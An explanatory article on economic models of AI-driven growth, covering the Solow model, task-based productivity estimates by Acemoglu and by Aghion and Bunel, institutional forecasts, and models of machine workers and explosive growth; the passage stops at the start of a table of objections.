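# Economic models of AI-driven growth and how their conclusions reach non-specialists

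## Growth rates, productivity and feedback: the background

Economic models of AI-driven growth are sets of equations for estimating how artificial intelligence (AI) could change an economy's growth rate. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Some models add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to that rate. Others have mostly the same structure but produce growth of 10 percent a year or more, or growth that keeps accelerating until the equations stop giving meaningful results. Much of the difference comes from feedback, which depends on whether the extra output from AI is used to produce more or better AI, and on how much each round adds to the next.

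### What an economy makes, and with what

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation before comparing years, so a rise in GDP means more output, such as haircuts or steel, rather than higher prices. GDP per person is the usual rough measure of average income.

To explain where GDP comes from, economists write down a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In words, output depends on how much capital there is (machines, buildings, software), how much labor people supply, and how well the economy uses the two. The commonest version in symbols is

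Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor do not explain. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure the other quantities and treat whatever remains as A, so it takes in new inventions and better management along with any errors in the measuring. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. In competitive markets it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third, and wages make up the rest.

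That exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If a bus company raises its fares by 10 percent and loses 4 percent of its passengers as a result, the elasticity of passenger numbers with respect to fares is −0.4. In the production function, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is a. If the number of machines rises by 1 percent while workers and know-how stay the same, output rises by about a third of a percent.

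### Why piling up machines stops working

Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of capital, such as machines, and 100 units of output. If it doubles its capital three times without adding workers, output rises to 126, then 159, then 200. Doubling output has taken eight times the capital. The first 100 extra units of capital added 26 units of output, while the last 400 added only 41. Economists call this diminishing returns. A second laptop, for example, adds less to an office worker's output than the first.

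Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, working separately, each built a theory of growth on this fact in 1956. Suppose a country saves 20 percent of its output and turns it into new capital, while 5 percent of its existing capital wears out each year. At first, new machines outnumber worn-out ones and the stock of capital grows. But each added machine brings less output, and so less saving, than the one before, while wear and tear rises in proportion to the stock. Growth stops when capital is worth four years of output (0.20 divided by 0.05), because new capital then only replaces what wears out. A country that saves 30 percent also stops growing, but with capital worth six years of output and income about 22 percent higher.

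In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reach the same conclusion with a more general formula. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula above fixes it at 1. If it is below 1, adding machines without adding workers raises output only up to a limit set by labor. If it is above 1, machines can replace people well enough for growth to continue through added capital alone, though nearly all income would then end up with the owners of capital. The labor share of income has instead stayed roughly constant through the industrial age, and most estimates put the elasticity below 1. AI matters to growth theory partly because it might raise the elasticity.

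The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). In the Solow model, long-run growth in income per person equals the growth rate of TFP divided by (1 − a). If a is one third, TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year supports income growth of 2 percent. Capital accounts for the other 0.67 percentage points, because a more productive economy produces more and so invests in more machines.

### Feedback, weak and strong

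In a feedback loop, an output becomes an input to its own later production. In a savings account, for example, interest increases the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest the next year. The balance still grows by the same percentage every year, so a feedback loop alone does not prove that growth must speed up, though popular accounts often treat it as proof.

The Solow economy also contains a feedback loop, but a weak one. If TFP rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, the country invests its usual share of the gain, and the capital stock eventually grows by 1 percent. The extra capital raises output by another third of a percent, which eventually leads to a third of a percent more capital, which raises output by a ninth of a percent. Each round adds a third as much as the one before, so the effect fades, and the total gain in output approaches 1.5 percent (1 + 1/3 +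 1/9 + …). If each round added as much as the last, growth would continue without new inventions, and if each added more, growth would accelerate. Much of the debate about AI and growth is over the size of that fraction.

Growth economists see two feedback loops through which AI could raise growth. In production, more output pays for more machines, and if those machines do the work of people, the supply of labor no longer limits output. In research, better machines help to invent still better ones. Trammell and Korinek write that capital would "self-replicate" in the first loop and "self-improve" in the second.

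### Why 2 percent

Any AI forecast has to start from the strange regularity of US economic growth. US GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 by 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Steady growth of 2 percent a year over those 144 years would give a factor of 17.3. On a ratio scale, where each step up the axis multiplies income by the same amount, constant percentage growth is a straight line, and US income per person has stayed close to one. *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's chart, points out that income has strayed a little above and below the line but has kept returning to it.

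Solow's model does not explain the slope of the line. It takes the growth of technology as given, which economists call exogenous growth. One later answer is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) summarized for general readers as the idea that growth comes from ideas and ideas come from people. Since ideas get harder to find, steady 2 percent growth needs ever more people looking for them. Jones, who has done most to develop the theory, offers it as one potential answer to the puzzle, and Trammell and Korinek call the causes of technology growth highly uncertain. Economists therefore know the 2 percent pattern far better than its cause, which makes the pattern an unreliable guide to what would end it.

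### A higher level, a higher rate, a rising rate

Headlines about AI and growth tend to run together three outcomes that have very little in common after the first decade.

Suppose AI makes the economy 10 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over ten years. Growth rises from 2 percent to almost 3 percent for that decade and then falls back to 2. The country remains permanently 10 percent richer than it would have been, but it grows no faster than before. This is a level effect, like the thriftier country's 22 percent gain.

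If growth instead rises to 3 percent permanently, the gap over the old path widens every year. Both paths are exponential because each grows by a constant percentage, so each has its own fixed doubling time.

In explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In a mild case, the rate might climb by 0.2 percentage points a year, from 2.2 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the thirtieth. Some writers use the term for any growth above a fixed threshold, such as ten times today's rate, even if the rate is constant.

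Starting each economy at 100 gives these incomes:

| After | 2% throughout | One-time 10% gain over ten years | 3% for good | Rate rises 0.2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 122 | 134 | 134 | 136 |
| 20 years | 149 | 163 | 181 | 223 |
| 30 years | 181 | 199 | 243 | 443 |

After ten years the three AI economies are almost impossible to tell apart. An observer who saw 3 percent growth in year ten could not know from GDP alone whether a boost was about to end or an acceleration had begun. GDP data from the next few years are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

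Doubling times make such figures easier to grasp. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of years a doubling takes, which is 35 years at 2 percent. The approximation gets worse as rates rise, but at 4.7 percent it is off by only about ten weeks. Over 15 years, growth of 2 percent a year raises income by about 35 percent, growth of 4.7 percent doubles it, and growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten.

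Explosive growth need not end in a singularity, the point at which a model's output becomes infinite in finite time. In the table's last column, output is finite at every date. A singularity requires the doubling time to shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must have stopped describing the economy by that date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population, and it implied an infinite population early in the twenty-first century.

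### One accelerating curve, or several steady ones

The world economy's growth has accelerated over the long run. *The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter by the economic historian Brad DeLong, puts growth in world output per person at perhaps 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1800, about 1 percent in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth. David Roodman, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls the pattern super-exponential, meaning that the bigger the world economy became, the faster it doubled, on average. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion, and it never came close to doubling that fast in the Middle Ages.

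Whether this record is relevant to AI depends on the curve fitted to it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson argued for a series of separate steady growth rates. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes, hunting (doubling every 230,000 years), farming (every 860 years) and industry (every 15 years), plus a fourth between farming and industry (every 58 years) that the fit required. His average error was 1.8 percent. The best single accelerating curve had an average error of 10 percent and implied infinite output in 2004, but it also had fewer adjustable parameters, so the comparison was not quite even. The early data are population guesses converted into output, which limits what either fit can prove.

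Hanson then estimated that if the pattern of jumps held once more, a new growth mode would begin within a century, with output doubling in weeks. In a later version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" this. The caution is warranted, since his projections from the long record have put the next jump anywhere from about 2025 to about 2150, and no such jump came in 2025. Trammell and Korinek conclude more modestly from the same history that constant growth is not a law of nature, because it has held for particular countries over a particular period. They consider neither it nor the acceleration before it a reliable guide to future growth.

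### From Good to the 2020s

Economists have worried about machines that replace workers since David Ricardo in 1821, and in 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon be able to replace all human labor. The idea of a loop in which machines design better machines has a separate origin. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He gave no reason to think that each round would bring a larger gain than the last, and he attached no growth rate to the loop.

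Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (about 2001) added machines able to do human work to an ordinary Solow model, with technology improving at a steady pace set outside the model and computer prices halving every two years. World growth rose from 4.3 percent a year, a doubling every 16 years, to 45 percent, a doubling every 18 months. This is not explosive growth in the sense used above, because the higher rate is constant. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, the result became extremely sensitive to the exponent on human labor. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth was no longer possible. Hanson also presented the idea to general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with a subtitle about billions of "brainy bugbots" stuffed into skyscrapers.

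For years, very few people worked on this. William Nordhaus of Yale, who took up the question before winning his Nobel Prize, brought it closer to the center of the profession with *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in final form as Nordhaus (2021). In his model, labor stays constant, the technology embodied in capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes, as Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nordhaus also tested six of the model's predictions against data, and four failed.

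Research then expanded quickly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage in the long process of capital taking over tasks, and extended the analysis to singularities. By 2023 there were enough models for Trammell and Korinek to write a review of them. The question has since reached general-interest economics journals. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects the tasks that machines do badly to slow the process. The Conversable Economist blog summarized the same article under the heading *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The heading is a fair summary of what Jones expects over that period, since any acceleration would come later.

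In September 2026 the research institute of the AI company Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and three others. The paper follows the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by then.

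## Estimates without feedback: adding up the tasks AI can do

The best-known modest estimates of AI's effect on growth come from a single multiplication, with no feedback loop. The share of the economy's work that AI affects, times the average cost saving on that work, is roughly the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). If AI cuts the cost of 5 percent of the economy's tasks by 15 percent on average, TFP rises by about 0.75 percent. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978.

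### Why the multiplication works, and for how long

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of an economy's production costs, and new software cuts its cost by 10 percent. The economy can now make everything it made before with 0.2 percent fewer resources. Those resources go into making other things, so output rises by about 0.2 percent. Firms also buy more bookkeeping, and some accountants move to other jobs. In a competitive economy these adjustments add almost nothing to output when the saving is small, because workers and machines were already earning about as much in one use as in another. Economists can therefore estimate the gain from bookkeeping's share of costs and the size of the saving, without information about how bookkeeping interacts with the rest of the economy.

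That convenience disappears when the saving is large. Take a task that accounts for 5 percent of costs and let its cost fall by either 10 percent or 90 percent. The true gain in output depends on the elasticity of substitution between this task and all the others:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if cost falls 10% | Gain if cost falls 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 0.50% | 4.7% |
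| 1 | 0.53% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 45% |
| Simple multiplication | 0.50% | 4.5% |

The multiplication gives the right answer for the small saving whatever the elasticity. For the large saving, the answer varies by a factor of ten depending on the elasticity, because production shifts toward whatever has become cheap when substitution is easy. The theorem therefore suits a technology that saves a quarter of the labor on some office tasks, but it is a poor guide to one that does most work for almost nothing.

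### Acemoglu's calculation, input by input

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the estimate that most later ones either copy or dispute. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a task-based model, which treats the economy as a list of tasks done by either people or machines, and then fills in four numbers.

A task is exposed if AI could do a large part of it. Exposed tasks account for 20 percent of GDP (19.9 percent before rounding). This figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated how much of each task in the US economy a language model could take over.

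**Share worth automating.** Even when AI can do a task, it may be cheaper to have a person do it. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that US firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the tasks it could handle. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all AI. Multiplying the two inputs gives an estimate that 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks will be affected by AI within ten years.

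The 27 percent saving in labor costs is the average from two studies, one of professional writing (40 percent) and one of customer-service agents (14 percent).

Labor makes up 53.5 percent of a task's cost. The calculation assumes that AI reduces only this part and leaves the cost of offices and equipment unchanged, so a 27 percent saving on labor becomes a 14.4 percent saving on the whole task.

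The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. The ten-year gain equals about half a year of ordinary US TFP growth.

A slightly different estimate, 0.71 percent, also circulates. It appeared in the first draft's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted, and the gap matches a change in the labor share, which was 57 percent in the draft. Acemoglu regards even this estimate as a ceiling. His evidence on savings comes from easy-to-learn tasks, where anyone can check whether the result is good. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because the right answer depends on context and may never become known. Allowing for such harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to 0.53 percent.

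### Ten times the answer from the same formula

Two months after that draft, Philippe Aghion, who would share the 2025 Nobel prize, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France made their own estimates of the same four inputs. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts the gain at 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. The MIT Stone Center's interactive page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs and lets readers enter their own. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66 percent and replaces his inputs one at a time.

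| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors are multiplied together. The share worth automating accounts for a third, and the cost saving for most of the rest. The labor share accounts for very little, and it differs only because Aghion and Bunel kept the 57 percent figure from Acemoglu's draft.

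The 60 percent exposure figure is also the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires instead of going through tasks. Their figure is a share of tasks, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. Two studies that did go through the tasks, Eloundou's and one by Gmyrek and colleagues, produced figures of 19.9 and 18.5 percent.

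A better objection to Acemoglu's 20 percent uses his own source. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do: none, under half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they also scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages. On that reading, a task scored 0.5 fails his test of more than 50 percent and is left out, although AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of it. Arnon puts these tasks back with a weight of 70 percent, raises the weight of the next category, and gets 40 percent of GDP, double Acemoglu's estimate.

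Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument about the share of exposed tasks worth automating. The 23 percent figure is for computer vision at the prices of the time, so holding it constant for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel take from a study of computing costs, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within a decade. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, the share reaches roughly 80 percent.

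The estimated cost saving also depends on smaller choices about which results to use. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment that found a 55.8 percent productivity gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because he considered the task too narrow. For customer-service agents, they use the gain of about 25 percent after three months rather than the 14 percent gain in the first month.

Using Arnon's exposure figure and the 50 percent for falling costs, while keeping Acemoglu's other inputs, gives a ten-year gain of 2.9 percent, or about 0.3 points a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge how uncertain these estimates are. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with every input at the bottom of its plausible range and 1.24 with every input at the top.

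Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without using tasks, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States with computers and the internet after 1995. A similar effect from AI would add 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Attributing the whole of each acceleration to the technology probably overstates its effect. Growth later fell back in both cases, and they expect the use of AI in production to raise growth only temporarily too, while firms adopt it.

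### The institutions' figures in one unit

Banks, consultancies and international bodies have produced many estimates of this type, but readers often see them in units that are not comparable. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen sets of figures in a column headed "Annual Excess Growth", but some are for TFP, some for labor productivity (output per hour worked) and some for GDP.

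Three conversions clear up most of the confusion. Dividing a ten-year gain in the level of output by ten gives approximately the points added to annual growth. Multiplying a gain in TFP by about 1.5 gives the gain in labor productivity, as in the Solow model. In the OECD's working paper *Miracle or Myth* (2024), for example, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth. If hours worked don't change, a gain in labor productivity raises GDP by the same number of points.

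Goldman Sachs's 2023 report predicted a 7 percent rise in the level of world GDP and a 1.5-point rise in US labor productivity growth. The two forecasts are compatible. Over ten years, the first is about 0.7 points of growth a year for the world, and the second adds up to a level gain of about 15 percent in a rich country that Goldman expected to benefit more. *A new look at the economics of AI*, an MIT Sloan article by Walsh, sets the 7 percent beside McKinsey's estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. That is 17 to 26 percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Reached over ten years, it would mean 1.6 to 2.3 points of growth a year, far above the 0.1 to 0.6 points that McKinsey gave for generative AI's effect on labor productivity.

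OECD economists have made several estimates by adapting Acemoglu's method to treat industries separately and let gains in one industry lower costs in others. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, found gains up to 50 percent smaller in several countries where finance and information technology make up less of the economy than in the United States or Britain. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covered 65 US industries and raised the top of the range of estimates.

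Two other recent estimates use different evidence. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on how people use its Claude models, implies 0.7 to 1.8 points a year within Acemoglu's accounting framework. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on investment in software, data and other intangible assets, in an abstract for a 2026 talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

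| Source and date | Published figure, points a year | What it measures | As labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | just under 1.5 | US labor productivity, once adoption is wide | 1.5 |
| McKinsey, June 2023 | 0.1–0.6 | labor productivity | 0.1–0.6 |
| Acemoglu, 2024, revised 2025 | 0.07 | US TFP | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024 | 0.68 | TFP | 1.0 |
| OECD, November 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP | 0.4–0.9 |
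| European Central Bank, March 2025 | 0.3 | euro-area TFP | 0.4 |
| International Monetary Fund, April 2025 | 0.2 | European TFP, five years | 0.3 |
| OECD, June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | labor productivity, most exposed G7 countries | 0.4–1.3 |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | 0.15 on average to 2035 | US TFP | 0.2 |
| Anthropic Economic Index, reported March 2026 | 0.7–1.8 | productivity | 0.7–1.8 |
| OECD economists, 2026 | up to 0.9 | US TFP | up to 1.4 |
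| Haskel, 2026 | up to 1.0 | US labor productivity | up to 1.0 |

The last column shows each estimate after investment has caught up, which may take longer than ten years. Anthropic's 2026 scenarios would fit in the same table because the MIT Stone Center converts them to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points of TFP growth a year to 2030.

Several of these dozen estimates use Acemoglu's formula and the same few experiments, so they are not independent. Cunningham's list gives the Bank for International Settlements a high 2.5 points, but the Bank had assumed a 1.5-point rise in productivity growth, based on Goldman's report and one other, and calculated what would follow. Copying also introduces errors. Apollo Academy (2026), in a table for investors, misstates Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points.

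Average growth figures also don't show when the gains arrive. Arnon multiplies the usual formula by an adoption rate based on how computers, the internet and cloud services spread. In his projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, after which its contribution shrinks. The economy is 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7 percent larger by 2075. AI permanently raises the level of output but adds less than 0.04 points to the long-run growth rate, and it adds that much only because the industries that gain most from AI also tend to grow faster. Goldman's economists were similarly cautious about timing. They raised their euro area growth forecast by 0.1 points from 2028 and 0.3 points by 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost*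 (2023).

No estimate in the table comes near growth of 10 percent a year, and the formula could not produce it. Even if exposure, profitability and labor savings were all 100 percent, with labor at 57 percent of costs, the gain would be 57 percent, or 4.6 points a year for a decade, after which the boost would end. The theorem would stop being valid long before gains reached that size.

### What the formula leaves out, and Acemoglu's defense

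The calculation covers only tasks that AI can already do or that raters in 2023 thought it could soon do. It leaves out new products, faster research, and any change in how much the economy invests.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) mainly object that the low estimates count only the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4. Some of the evidence comes from even older models, since the professionals in the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. Acemoglu would reply that the tasks still out of reach are the hard-to-learn ones, where savings will be smaller. That is a reason to expect less from each new task, but his estimate depends just as much on how many tasks will come within reach in ten years, which this reply doesn't address.

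Estimates based on cost savings leave out new products and new kinds of work, which could add to output. Acemoglu objects that some of these will do harm. Companies will pay people to design algorithms for online manipulation, and the payments count toward GDP even if users end up worse off. He concedes that AI could create valuable new tasks, for instance by giving nurses and electricians reliable information on the job, but doubts that the industry is heading that way. Arnon also leaves out product quality, and notes that AI could lower it. Acemoglu's objection is fair as a point about welfare but weaker as a forecast of measured GDP, which would include the harmful products along with the good ones.

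Unlike the explosive estimates, these leave out faster research. Acemoglu omits it because he thinks AI is unlikely to transform science on a large scale within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also omit it, but for that reason they see their 0.68 as a lower bound. They think an increase in the production of ideas would raise the growth rate permanently, though they don't estimate by how much. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek did put a number on it in 2023, which Cunningham quotes. They first calculated that raising productivity by 30 percent in cognitive work, which makes up 60 percent of the economy, would produce a gain of 18 percent over ten years. Then they added one percentage point a year for faster innovation, which they assumed rather than derived from a model of research. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of 33 percent without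 AI.

Investment is the easiest omission to correct in part. Multiplying by 1.5, as in the table, accounts for the usual rounds of investment and raises Acemoglu's 0.66 percent to about 1 percent of GDP. But if AI lets capital do work that only people could do before, each round adds more than the usual third of the round before, and 1.5 is too small.

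## Machines that replace workers: the investment loop

In the Solow model, investment runs into diminishing returns because new machines share the same workers. A machine that could do any worker's job would remove that limit. Investment could then add to the workforce as well as the equipment, and each round could raise output as much as the last. The growth rate would depend on what the machines cost and how much they produce.

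### From a fixed workforce to Y = B × K

Take the production function Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), and suppose that a machine worker, a computer or robot able to replace an average employee in any job, costs c dollars. The economy can now divide its capital between ordinary equipment and machine workers. Doubling the capital doubles both. The production function doubles output whenever equipment and labor both double, so output doubles too. People still add something, but their contribution becomes negligible as the machines multiply. Output is then proportional to capital:

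Y = B × K

B is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. (Economists usually write Y = AK and speak of AK models, but A already stands for total factor productivity.) The most productive split puts a share a of the capital into equipment and the rest into machine workers, which gives

B = A × a^a × ((1−a)/c)^(1−a)

Better technology raises B, and so do cheaper machine workers. Each halving of their price raises B by about 60 percent.

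Each year the economy invests a share s of its output, which adds s × B × K to its capital, and loses a share d of its capital to wear and tear. Capital therefore grows at the rate s × B − d, and output grows at the same rate:

growth = s × B − d

Unlike in Solow's economy, output per dollar of capital stays at B however much capital piles up, so growth never stops.

### Why full automation alone gives 2 percent

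The United States had about $70 trillion of capital in 2019 and produced about $20 trillion of output, according to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research institute Epoch AI. Each dollar of capital produced about 29 cents of output a year. Suppose the country invests 25 percent of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and full automation leaves output per dollar of capital unchanged. Investment then adds 7.1 percent to the capital stock each year (0.25 × 0.286) and wear removes 5 percent, so capital and output grow 2.1 percent a year, about as fast as US income per person already grows.

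This growth would still be unusual, because it would need no inventions and no additional people. It would also be faster at first, while firms bought machine workers to go with the equipment they already had. In this example, the early phase adds a one-time gain of about 40 percent to output before growth settles at 2.1 percent.

For growth to reach 16 percent a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce three times as much. The last column of the table shows how cheap a machine worker would have to be, calculated from the formula for B with Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 180 million US workers and a labor exponent of 0.7.

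| Output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth | Price of a machine worker |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 (today's) | 2% | $160,000 |
| $0.57 | 9% | $60,000 |
| $0.86 | 16% | $34,000 |
| $1.43 | 31% | $16,000 |

Saving more can't make up for expensive machines. If each dollar of machines produces 29 cents of output a year, investing half of all output gives 9 percent growth, and even an economy that consumed nothing would grow only 24 percent. Full automation makes the investment loop possible, but its speed depends mainly on the price and productivity of the machines.

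Neither has to stay constant. If ordinary technical progress raised B by 1.33 percent a year, growth would climb from 2.1 to 4.3 percent over 20 years and keep rising. Computing hardware has been getting cheaper much faster than that. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of its price about every 2.5 years. At that pace, a $160,000 machine worker would cost $34,000 in less than six years if chips were its only expensive part.

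### What a machine worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of a machine that can replace a worker from the computing power of the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a report for Open Philanthropy, was that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of matching it at about $15,000 per worker. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output would then just reach growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth and roughly ten times the world's present rate.

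The estimate is very sensitive to what goes into it:

- Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is ten times larger. A machine worker would then cost $150,000, and the example above would give growth of less than 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price.
- Their threshold leaves out wear and tear, although they assume that an AI chip lasts three years. If all capital wore out at 30 percent a year, an economy investing 20 percent would hardly grow at all. They reply that saving 40 percent would restore explosive growth, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much.
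- An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000 in the source they cite, from 2015, and they leave robot bodies out of the price. If every machine worker needed one, growth in the example would be about 4 percent.
- Investment takes time to turn into working factories. With delays of about three years, their own correction cuts growth to roughly 60 percent of the original figure. They consider this small beside the other uncertainties, but it would turn 30 percent growth into 19 percent.

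Other omissions make the estimate too cautious. Software may come to need less computation than the brain does, and developers can copy the best system, unlike the best employee, as often as they like. A price low enough for double-digit growth is therefore easy to imagine for desk work within a decade or two. There is much less evidence about physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of capable robots among their open questions.

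### Trammell and Korinek's range of outcomes

Even with cheap machine workers, another input may run short, and people's wages may rise or collapse. Trammell and Korinek sort the models in their review by what happens to growth, to labor's share of income and to wages. These are some of the cases in which machines produce goods:

| What machines can do | Growth | Labor's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
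| Help workers but replace them poorly; machines keep improving | No lasting change | Rises toward 100% | Rise somewhat |
| Replace workers well but imperfectly; machines keep improving | Rate rises without limit | Falls toward zero | Rise ever faster |
| Replace workers perfectly; machines keep improving | Rate rises without limit | Falls toward zero | Low and flat |
| Same, but production also needs a fixed amount of land | Higher, constant rate | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |
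| Replace workers perfectly, but land is very hard to replace | No lasting change | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |
| Make goods without people, but not robots | One-time rise | Stays above zero | Flat |
| Make both goods and robots without people | Higher, constant rate | Falls toward zero | Low and flat |

The table's second and third rows differ only in whether machines are perfect replacements for people, yet wages soar in one and stagnate in the other. If people remain even slightly different from machines, adding machines makes each person's work more valuable. But no employer will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine that is a perfect replacement. In the US example, average pay is about $78,000 today, assuming labor receives 70 percent of GDP. It would fall to about $46,000 with machine workers at $160,000 each and to about $29,000 with machine workers at $34,000.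 Total income would grow quickly, but the gains would go to the machines' owners.

The last two rows come from a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray. If building robots always takes some human work, robots raise the ceiling on output, but growth still stops when output reaches it. For the investment loop to close and growth to continue, a robot that works on making robots must add more than one robot to the total. Mookherjee and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity condition, after the mathematician who studied self-replicating machines, though the growth it allows in their model has a constant rate and never reaches a singularity.

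Trammell and Korinek also consider changes in the investment rate. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff built a model in which young people save half their wages and retired people spend everything they have. AI makes this economy poorer because better robots lower wages, the young then save less, and the next generation inherits less capital and produces less. The opposite effect seems likelier in practice, because people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages.

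Most formulas in the review ignore wear and tear, which is reasonable for classifying outcomes but not for predicting rates. With the US figures above, leaving it out would raise calculated growth from 2 percent to 7. Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to their cases. They mainly conclude that faster growth appears in a wide range of models, and that most economists overlook it because their profession prefers models in which growth stays constant. That criticism is fair, but the number of models with fast growth is weak evidence of how likely it is, since each model assumes that machines have the necessary abilities.

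### Nine objections and how Erdil and Besiroglu rate them

Erdil and Besiroglu do give odds. They find tenfold growth plausible because AI could speed up research, the number of machine workers could grow very quickly, and even incomplete automation could produce a large burst of output. They then rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, with "unlikely" meaning a 10 to 33 percent chance and "very unlikely" meaning 1 to 10 percent.

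| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
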